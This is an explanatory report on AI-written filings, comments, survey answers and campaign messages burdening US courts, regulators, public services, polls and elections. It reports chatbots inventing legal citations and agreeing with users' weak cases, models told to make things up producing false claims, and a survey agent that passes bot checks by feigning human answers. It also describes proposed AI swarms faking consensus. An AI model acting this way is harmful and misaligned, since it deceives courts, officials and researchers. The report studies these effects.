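To tune their detectors, the Stanford team needed documents that AI had certainly helped to write. They used nearly 1,000 filings from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, who records decisions in which judges caught someone citing cases that don't exist. They added a set of controls, then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like these filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara the share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. In San Francisco it was also above a third, excluding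 debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

AI use rose most steeply among people without lawyers. Focal News reported in *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) that their rate of AI use in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, while the rate for lawyers was about a third.

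The Stanford figures are more trustworthy than the federal ones because the team calibrated them on legal filings known to involve AI. But those filings cited invented cases, so they came from people who didn't check the citations. Carefully edited complaints may look different, so the true share of filings involving AI is probably higher. Santa Clara County also includes much of Silicon Valley, where people may have started using chatbots sooner than elsewhere.

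Most of the effect will be in state courts, because they handle more than 90% of American civil litigation. Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one party has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Germany's social courts and the British system for money claims, which the next section covers, are under similar pressure.

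### Invented citations and the courts' response

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and a language model can invent a decision with a convincing name, court and date. In 2023 Judge Castel, in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of invented cases (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). When Bloomberg Government published *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about such filings held 712 entries, about 90% of them from 2025. By 7 September 2026 it held 2,022, according to ComplexDiscovery. Most of the decisions involve people without lawyers. The database includes only filings that a judge noticed and wrote about, so some of the growth probably reflects judges looking harder.

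Checking citations takes time. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of false citation. A database search will catch a case that doesn't exist or a reference that leads to a different case. But a person or program has to read the decision to catch a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor who worked on the detection study, told Focal News that he worries about AI arguments that contain nothing made up but that courts still shouldn't rely on.

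Penalties for lawyers are growing. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which may be a record, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Some judges are more lenient. One in Los Angeles fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99, a cent below the amount that would have required a report to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

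Whoever signs a complaint is responsible for it, with or without a lawyer, so courts haven't had to decide whose act an AI-written filing is, as they have had to with AI agents that shop online. But someone who sues without a lawyer has no law licence to lose and may be unable to pay a fine. Judges can instead strike that person's filings. Law360 Pulse quotes Judge Schiltz of Minnesota, who dismissed one suit, saying a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer, helped defend a case in which a woman filed five or six very long amended complaints that he thinks AI helped write. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

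Courts also have formal ways to limit what people file. The federal rules require "a short and plain statement" of the claim, and a judge can make someone with a record of abusive lawsuits get permission before filing another. When a plaintiff applies for a fee waiver, the judge can dismiss a frivolous case before the defendant has to respond. These limits work better against a few persistent litigants than against many new ones. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of the AI-flagged complaints came from people new to the sample, compared with 70.2% of the others. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers also fell, from 42.3% to 35.9%, so fee-waiver screening now covers a smaller part of the caseload. The drop also suggests that the new plaintiffs are not mainly the poorest.

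Defendants pay for the extra suits as well. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that attorneys for mortgage servicers, the companies that collect homeowners' payments, face a wave of self-represented suits containing invented citations and discredited arguments. Shah and Levy expect a similar problem for federal agencies, whose cost of answering a complaint hasn't fallen along with the cost of writing one.

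Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use more AI assistance, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. They note that current guidance does not allow federal judges to use AI to draft opinions.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a narrower use of AI: helping people review default judgments, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. In 188 debt collection cases where the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, they found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. An AI assistant that cited the relevant documents cut reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%, with the largest gains on checks that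 required a long search. This would protect defendants, who account for little of the rise in self-representation.

### Is anyone winning more?

The argument for welcoming the new lawsuits is that many of the people filing them had no other way into court. David Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* that people without lawyers often face banks, corporate landlords or the government. He thinks policymakers should consider what an imperfect tool can do for people who would otherwise have no help. Nan Zhong, a manager at Google, sued four universities that had rejected his son, alleging racial discrimination. He had approached about 80 lawyers and organisations, but none took the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. Law360 Pulse reported in August 2026 that they had partly defeated a motion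 to dismiss one of them.

Georgetown Law objects to calling people who sue without a lawyer a burden, because a handful of companies file most of the predatory debt suits and hope to win by default.

Shah and Levy expected easier drafting to bring in weaker cases, but they found little sign of it. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, judgments against self-represented litigants fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Georgetown Law interprets the drop in judgments against these litigants as an improvement. But a dismissal is usually a loss too, and dismissals and such judgments together fell only from 79% to 76%.

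The share of cases that settle has stayed similar while the number of cases has grown much larger, so more people are getting something. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records don't show how much those settlements were worth, and a company may pay a small sum on a weak claim because fighting it would cost more.

Among cases that had ended, Cohen-Sasson found worse results for AI-flagged complaints than for unflagged ones from the same period. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others. Yet the flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of six legal citations per thousand words, compared with four in complaints from before ChatGPT. Flagged plaintiffs won 6.4% of the cases that reached a judgment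 and the others won 8.4%, but the flagged figure represents only three wins in 47 cases, too few to draw any conclusion from the difference.

Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. Judges look at the facts when deciding whether a claim is plausible, but chatbots are better at supplying citations than at drawing out what happened to a particular person. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, whereas a lawyer might have warned them that the case was weak. Easier drafting may also let in weaker cases.

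Cohen-Sasson's method of identifying AI use probably accounts for part of the gap too. It flags complaints that still read like a chatbot's, so it misses people who used AI to understand the law and then wrote in their own words. The comparison is therefore better evidence about pasting in a chatbot's draft than about using AI in general. The gap is also compatible with the stable outcomes Shah and Levy found, because flagged complaints were still a minority in the years they studied.

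Cohen-Sasson concludes that AI has done more to help people draft court papers than to help them get a remedy, but argues that filing has some value even for people who lose, because a court has at least heard their complaint. This argument seems fair for someone like Zhong, who understood the odds and could not find a lawyer. It is less convincing for Tyminski's opponent, who may have had a good claim and lost it.

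## Public services and consultations receiving machine-written requests

The number of responses can matter in a public consultation, whereas a court decides each lawsuit on its own merits. Officials ask residents what they think of a proposal, and many of them will take a large number of letters as a sign of strong feeling. Anyone who can produce many letters can therefore hope to influence the decision, even if few residents agree with them.

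### The campaign against California's heater rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules that would have moved households from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have had targets for electric models of 30% of sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and would have paid a fee on each gas model, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. Residents could still have bought gas heaters. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

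The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with a handful of comments on most agenda items. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

The following February, a Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

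Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. The 20,000 emails would then be a response rate of at most 4%, which is believable if people only had to click a button. Klink said CiviClick had guaranteed its results and had reached its targets early in both rounds of the campaign. Such a guarantee gives a contractor a motive to inflate the numbers, but it is not evidence that CiviClick did so.

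Some of the emails also gave the agency's staff reason for suspicion. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the comments. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent their comments and three said they knew nothing about them.

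The agency concluded that five replies were too few to judge the whole batch. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, three unauthorised comments out of five would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the batch being unauthorised. The sample was probably not random. People who learn that a stranger has used their name have more reason to reply than people who clicked a button and forgot about it, which would make forgery look more common than it was. But if some of the addresses were fake, nobody would have replied from them, and the check would have missed the worst cases.

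There is less evidence that AI wrote the emails than that some of them were forged. Clevinger denies using AI in this campaign but confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Dylan Plummer, who campaigns for electric heating at the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. People retelling the story have mostly left out the uncertainty about whether AI was used. By June 2026 a state senator was citing "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI".

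It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence. But Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. The vote was 7–5, so any of these pressures could have changed the result.

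Environmental groups asked prosecutors to investigate possible fraud. In March 2026, 22 state and local politicians made the same request to the state attorney general and four district attorneys, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March, and the state legislature was still relying on press reports in June.

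The politicians' letter also covered a campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed group used a different platform, Speak4, to send emails about air pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people whose names were on emails they had not agreed to send. In North Carolina, a campaign that involved CiviClick sent emails supporting a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied, the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

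### Fake comments before language models

Public consultations were receiving machine-written comments well before chatbots. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The commission received more than 22 million comments and repealed the rules that December. In May 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

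The fake comments on repealing US net neutrality rules came from both sides. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The campaign's contractors hired marketing firms to sign up real people, usually by offering rewards such as gift cards, but most of these firms made up the people's consent. New York Attorney General Letitia James found no evidence that the broadband companies had known directly about the fabrication. Three of the marketing firms paid $4.4 million in penalties. A 19-year-old college student who opposed repeal used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments under invented names.

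The broadband campaign cost about 50 cents per comment, so fake comments were already cheap. Language models mainly make them harder for officials to spot. Most of the 2017 comments repeated a few standard texts, so researchers could sort them by computer. Campaigners still need people's permission to use their names, and the most serious allegation in both cases is that they didn't get it. Investigators can establish that only by contacting the people named or obtaining the contractors' records. James's office could subpoena those records, but its investigation still took more than three years, and the commission had repealed the rules long before it ended. The air district had no subpoena power, and it got five replies from the people it contacted.

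### California's new law

Christopher Cabaldon, a state senator and former mayor, introduced SB 1159 the day after the Los Angeles Times published its story. In Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, he argues that public comment depends on effort, which shows officials how much an issue matters to people, and asks how a mayor can know this once AI has reduced the effort to zero. At a committee hearing that KALW (2026) reported on, he described small local governments trying to find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours.

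The bill passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the default date for laws passed that session, according to RCRC's *State Senate and Assembly Conclude the 2025-26 Legislative Session* (2026).

The final text of *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) amends seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and environmental review so that "person" no longer includes AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. Residents may still use AI, including agents, to take part, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". An agent that sends an office forty overlapping requests could fail that test even if the resident never meant to cause trouble, so officials don't have to determine intent.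 The law also prohibits knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency.

The new prohibition probably would not have changed much in the heater case. It covers only deception that uses AI, so it would not apply if Clevinger is telling the truth. Forging 20,000 signatures with an ordinary template does not violate it. In a press release, the Office of Senator Christopher Cabaldon had complained about public relations firms that use software to flood officials' inboxes, sometimes in real residents' names, and that software need not involve AI. AB 1736, an amendment to the state's political ethics law that Newsom signed in July, may cover some of the gap. *Governor Newsom signs legislation 7.13.2026* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) lists the bill's subject as "lobbyist employers: fictitious appearances".

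Agencies may use the detection tools that an earlier state law requires AI companies to provide. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) describes those tools as checking images, audio and video, and the 20,000 emails were text.

Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy pointed out that people in California may comment at local meetings under an alias, so an official checking whether a commenter was human would probably have to invade that person's privacy. The First Amendment Coalition worried that an agency could label an inconvenient requester an AI and ignore the request. Both added that agencies can already refuse records requests that are too broad or burdensome. The committee addressed some of these objections by adding the protection for residents who use AI themselves. It also acknowledged that no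 agency treats AI systems as people, so it was unsure what the bill would do.

Even so, the definition should help an agency that receives messages from a bot acting on its own, though it helps little with messages that carry a resident's name, as all those in the heater campaign did.

### How the 84 cases were chosen

The 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected give a broader view than newspaper investigations, which tend to find the most dramatic campaigns. Most of the cases involve ordinary people dealing with ordinary offices. The researchers used a language model with web search to list 2,288 candidate services. The model researched almost all of them and recommended dropping about 95%. One of the three researchers checked its recommendations by hand.

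A case qualified if AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed, and an official or credible outside source blamed AI for the change. The change in demand had to appear in official statements or actions or in another good source, and a rising line on a graph was not enough. The requirement that someone blame AI excluded the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

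The heater campaign would probably have qualified, since a major newspaper linked the surge to an AI platform, though the company denies that it used AI. Schmitz and colleagues accept that relying on credible sources to attribute cases to AI may have led them to include some cases wrongly and exclude many real ones.

Most of the services accept free text, often of any length, which suits the easily produced legal writing behind 87% of the cases. Requests became longer or more complicated in 76 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes occurring in 42. In 34 cases, about two in five, requests became longer or more complicated but not more numerous. A limit on requests per person would not help those services.

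Most of the cases involve people acting in good faith. The exceptions include claimants in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to seek disability benefits, and a few organised campaigns, some of them aimed at American voter rolls. The strain on services has been moderate so far, and less than some earlier mass comment campaigns caused.

Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claim, but they argue that anyone who doubts AI's role has to explain why sources in so many countries and services would independently make the same mistake. This is reasonable, but the sources are less independent than the argument suggests. Officials in different countries have read the same news about chatbots, and many will now suspect AI whenever they receive a long, fluent letter. The model was searching for surges linked to AI, so it was unlikely to collect services where demand stayed flat. Only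 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time. The dataset is good evidence that officials in many places think AI is adding to their work, but it can't be used to estimate what share of services is affected or how much of any increase is due to AI.

### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues set out a risk matrix of 13 factors to help governments judge which services are at risk. Five concern how likely a service is to be flooded with requests: how capable AI agents have become, how many people can use them, how easily an agent can deal with the service, how much effort a request used to take, and how much an applicant stands to gain. The other eight concern how bad the flooding would be. Four of these cover the service's ability to absorb extra work, and the rest cover rigid budgets and entitlements, legal duties to process every request, budgets that assume many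 eligible people won't apply, and the cost of each successful request.

Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about pensions, health insurance and welfare benefits, have little protection against a surge in machine-written claims. They accept written claims of any length, and anyone can get a free chatbot to write a legal argument in German. The main obstacle used to be understanding why an office had refused a benefit and how to challenge the refusal, and a chatbot can now help with both. Claimants need no lawyer and pay no court fees, and those who succeed may receive a monthly payment for years.

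In social courts, a judge has to read each claim, and the law requires the court to investigate the facts itself instead of relying on what the two sides submit. The courts are funded on the assumption that most people who are refused a benefit will not sue. If a claim succeeds, the government pays for the benefit as well as the hearing. Caseloads at some of these courts rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts attribute most of the rise to AI. Some of the letters they receive are more than 4,000 pages long. People now challenge costly refusals more often, but there is no evidence that they win more often.

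Most of the severe cases share two features. A successful request is worth a lot to the applicant or forces the government to do a lot of work, and only the difficulty of applying kept the number of requests down. Objections to property valuations in the Netherlands and money claims in the British courts have both.

Comparing the social courts with other services helps show which features matter. A freedom of information request is also easy for a chatbot to write, but it rarely earns the requester any money, and authorities can often refuse a burdensome one. Tax returns can be lucrative and complicated, but the limit of one return per person per year limits the surge. A public consultation is worth little to most individual commenters but can be worth a great deal to a company. The matrix therefore predicts a few organised campaigns rather than many people commenting separately, which is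 what happened in Los Angeles.

No one has yet checked whether services that score badly on the matrix are the ones that later get flooded with requests. Some of its factors come from theory and from earlier surges in demand.

### Friction or capacity

A government that receives more requests than it can handle can either suppress demand or add capacity. It can suppress demand by adding friction or by making a successful request less valuable, for example by cutting a benefit. It can add capacity by redesigning the service, hiring staff or using AI to process requests. Governments had responded explicitly to the surge in 56% of the 84 cases. They added friction in 14 cases, redesigned some part of the service in 13 and introduced AI tools in 21.

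By these counts, governments prefer to add capacity, but most of the additions are small. All 13 redesigns were minor, such as a South Korean service for checking that case numbers are genuine, and most of the AI tools are just as narrow.

Adding friction is faster because it usually requires little that is new. Japanese officials used internet addresses to block some submissions to a consultation on energy policy. Australia's government, which already has a payment system, considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-written ones. Even when friction requires a change in the law, the change can be narrow. The Netherlands, for example, stopped companies from collecting fees for certain requests they filed on other people's behalf.

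A serious redesign requires several agencies to agree on shared records or data standards, often needs legislation, and can take years or decades. An office that starts one when the surge arrives will finish too late to help. Officials may therefore choose friction even if they do not think it is the better policy, because nothing else will work by next month.

Friction falls hardest on people who are poor, unused to computers or otherwise vulnerable, and it often does little to stop an organised campaign. If the air district had charged $1 per comment, the heater campaign would have cost about $20,000 more, a small sum for an industry facing fees on every gas heater it sells. Every resident who wanted to comment would have needed a bank card. A charge would have been more effective in 2017, when it would have roughly tripled the cost of the broadband companies' campaign, but it would also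 have deterred many of the people who wrote their own comments.

Requiring people to appear in person excludes a different group. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that online comments had opened consultations to carers, shift workers and people with disabilities. The air district is now considering a secure portal and a check that every commenter is human. Hickler warns that intrusive checks can put people off and suggests asking for something small, such as a ZIP code. This would be a weak defence against a company with a database of half a million residents, since the database presumably includes their addresses. Digital identity could limit each person to one comment without a fee, though it raises problems that a later section covers. Other agencies are considering screening out comments that look AI-generated, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails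 Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This would also remove comments from residents who used a chatbot to tidy up the wording of their own opinions.

Some kinds of friction are also becoming less effective, because software can now solve many of the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. As agents improve, fees and in-person visits are likely to remain effective longest, but they are also the kinds that most often keep out people with little money or time. In many countries, it is illegal to charge for welfare applications.

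### The case for more requests

The best argument for welcoming the surge is that it includes eligible people who never used to apply. Legislatures grant benefits to everyone who qualifies, but governments often budget on the assumption that many won't claim. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. If a chatbot helps an eligible person claim, the extra spending is money the legislature had already promised. A backlog of valid claims would then suggest that the service never had enough staff or money to do what the law requires.

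AI also helps people with matters other than benefits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that it helps people draft comments, prepare testimony and request information, and that it may be especially valuable for people with disabilities. The committee also quoted the First Amendment Coalition's example of a reporter or researcher who uses an AI tool to request the same records from many agencies. This work is useful, but it can look like flooding to each agency.

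The committee's analysis also describes Objector, a British service built by Hannah and Paul George, who live in Kent, after they spent what they estimated as hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque. It scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes the letter. It can also write a speech for the planning committee. Neighbours without money can now get some of the expertise that developers pay for. But many of the objections will be to new homes, and the people who would have lived in them mostly don't know yet that they have a reason to write in, so cheaper letters help the neighbours who already know about the plan.

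Whether the extra requests are a gain in a given service depends largely on how many of them are justified. In the US federal courts, the share of self-represented cases that settled stayed roughly steady as their number grew, so more people got settlements. There is no comparable evidence that the new claims in the German social courts succeed. If most of them fail, judges will spend time on them while people with strong claims wait longer. The argument that extra requests are a gain is strongest for benefits, because the law fixes who is entitled and an official can check. It is weaker for consultations, where comments are useful to officials mainly because they show what actual residents think.

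Even valid requests cost money to process. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reported in November 2026 that British public bodies were dealing with more and longer complaints with no extra budget. If an office with a fixed number of staff receives twice as many valid claims, it will pay everyone later, including people who would have applied without AI.

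## Elections and opinion surveys when respondents and campaigners may be software

AI agents do little to make casting false votes easier. In almost every American state, a person must register before voting, and the state normally checks a driving licence number or part of a Social Security number against official records. Poll workers mark each name off a list, and a postal ballot goes to the voter's registered address. Someone who wanted to cast a thousand false votes would need a thousand registrations and would commit a crime with each one.

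The activities around the vote are much more open than voting itself. Anyone can text voters, argue about candidates online or join a paid survey panel, and in many states one voter can challenge another's registration. As with comments to regulators, nobody checks closely who takes part, and the law often protects anonymity. A campaign could once hold only as many conversations as its volunteers could manage, and a pollster could treat a coherent set of answers as one citizen's opinion.

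### What the persuasion experiments measured

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) reported experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the election experiments, participants had a short chat with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, people who opposed the model's candidate moved by about ten points. Even the smaller American shifts were larger than those from video advertisements, which typically move people by less than a point.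 About a third of the effect remained a month later.

Nature Asia (2025) noted that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the results may not carry over to a real campaign. They had also agreed to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a text. A shift of a few points on a preference scale is not the same as a changed vote, particularly for someone who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100.

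*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The study had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling the model about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Instructing it to supply facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

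Many of those claims were wrong. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% of the time when told to use information. A model that has to keep making claims eventually makes bad ones. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. David Rand, an author of both papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that it is "not like lies are more compelling than truth". Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. In the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai worry that instructions to be truthful did not prevent this.

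The *Science* study also showed that AI persuasion does not require a leading company's model. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the replies of a small open model that can run on a laptop. This raised the small model's effect from about six points to nine, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Safety rules at the big AI companies therefore can't prevent this use of AI, because a campaign or a foreign government can use an open model instead.

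*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. Speed accounted for most of the difference, since the AI wrote 294 words a message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

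The same team contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This decline matters for elections because campaigns start many months before the vote. By election day, a chat in the last week of October would keep more of its effect than one in March, though no one in these experiments was deciding whom to vote for that week. The experiments tested policy opinions among paid British volunteers, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers doubt that many people would talk politics with a bot for that long without being paid.

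### An AI that answers surveys

These experiments depend on online panels, as do most opinion polls. Panel members earn small sums for answering questionnaires, and researchers include attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, to catch people who click at random. Until recently, sensible answers were good evidence that the respondent was a person.

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that fills in surveys on its own. It takes on a persona with an age, education and politics, remembers its earlier answers, and writes open-ended replies that match the persona's education. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks over 6,000 trials. It also passed logic puzzles. On "reverse shibboleths", which detect machines by asking questions that they can answer easily and most people can't,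 it passed by giving plausible wrong answers.

Westwood then calculated that adding between 10 and 52 false responses, at about five cents each, would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls taken before the 2024 election. So few were needed because the race was close. If a poll of 1,500 people finds 740 for one candidate and 725 for the other, with the rest undecided, 16 false respondents are enough to reverse the lead. Weighting, in which a pollster counts some groups more heavily to match the population, can reduce the number needed if the false respondents claim to belong to a group that rarely answers surveys.

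Westwood's study established that an agent can pass as a person, but it did not measure how many agents are taking surveys or how hard it would be to enrol dozens of them with a panel company that checks identity documents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply that Westwood overstated the case and conflated several different risks. The journal that published the study rejected the reply. One author of the reply works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports a newer analysis, co-written by two Prolific employees, which found that chatbots had not yet got into survey data to any great extent. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data and had no part in the work, called it rigorous. Prolific has an obvious interest in the result, but it also has the best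 access to the evidence.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as contamination. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy text, paste text or both on one open-ended question. They were probably people using a chatbot to help with a dull task, which spoils a study of how people write but may not change which candidate they say they support. Fraud by people is also older and better documented than fraud by software. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes social networks where people trade tips on getting into paid surveys. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who knew little English and wanted the money.

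Westwood's warning is credible because people who already cheat on surveys for a living have a strong financial motive to automate when a survey pays a dollar or more and an agent can finish it for five cents. The remedy is to recruit people by post from random addresses or to interview them in person, which costs far more than an open online panel. National polling firms can pass that cost on to clients, but a doctoral student or a small local newspaper would probably have to go without the survey.

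### Coordinated accounts

A campaign that controlled many accounts could try to make an opinion look popular instead of arguing for it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, by Daniel Schroeder, Jonas Kunst and colleagues (*Science*, January 2026), describes how this might work. A central program would give the accounts a common goal, but each would have its own personality and memory and write in different words. The accounts would map a community, join it, and post about other things for months before turning to politics. They could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that got a response. Russia's Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of employees to run its fake American accounts in 2016, and many of those accounts repeated each other closely enough for platforms to find them.

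The article's main concern is false consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what those around them seem to think, so a few hundred convincing accounts in a local group could change what its members feel able to say. Rand and several of the other persuasion researchers co-wrote the article, but it is an argument about a possible threat. It includes no experiment with a swarm, no count of swarms in operation, and no test of whether members of a real community would change their minds. Older evidence gives some reason for doubt. Gregory Eady and colleagues compared Americans' exposure to the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 with later surveys of the same people. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. Those accounts were much cruder than the ones the *Science* article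 describes, but they also mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and more convincing accounts might have the same problem.

### Challenges to the voter roll

Campaigners can challenge names on the voter roll without persuading anyone. In Georgia, a 2021 law confirmed that one voter may challenge any number of others. ProPublica found in 2023 that six activists had filed about 89,000 of the roughly 100,000 challenges made since then, and that about 11,100 had succeeded. The rule was written as if challengers would be neighbours who knew that someone had moved away, but the activists were comparing lists on a computer.

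Comparing lists produces errors even when the data are accurate. Suppose a large state has 1,000 voters with the same common name, whose birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years. Those years contain about 21,900 dates, and 1,000 people make about 500,000 pairs, so about 23 pairs will share a birth date as well as a name. Someone looking for people registered twice would challenge all of them. Change-of-address lists also include students, soldiers and people who have had their post sent to a relative, without having lost the right to vote.

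Officials have to examine each challenge, and a voter who misses the notice may have to prove where they live when they arrive to vote. Federal law bars states from removing voters in bulk during the 90 days before a federal election, and the Justice Department said in 2024 that this covers removals based on large-scale computer matching by private groups. The law doesn't stop new challenges during that period, so county offices may face the most paperwork when they are busiest.

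Language models add fairly little to the work of matching voter rolls against other records, which ordinary software already did well enough to cause problems. They could make the resulting challenges to voters' registrations harder to dismiss by looking up each voter and writing a separate explanation with supporting detail. Some of the surges that Schmitz and colleagues collected were campaigns against American voter rolls, but counties handle challenges separately, so it is hard to tell how much AI added nationally in 2026.

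### AI in the midterms of November 2026

Campaign texting was the closest real-world equivalent of the persuasion experiments. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) described companies that train bots to sound like a candidate. A person usually writes the first message, and the bot takes over when a voter answers. One company, Convos, worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and by July 2026 had reached about half of its target of 100 for the year. Republicans adopted the technology faster, but some Democrats used it too. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, said he was "personally pretty against AI" but had decided to use chatbots to text voters.

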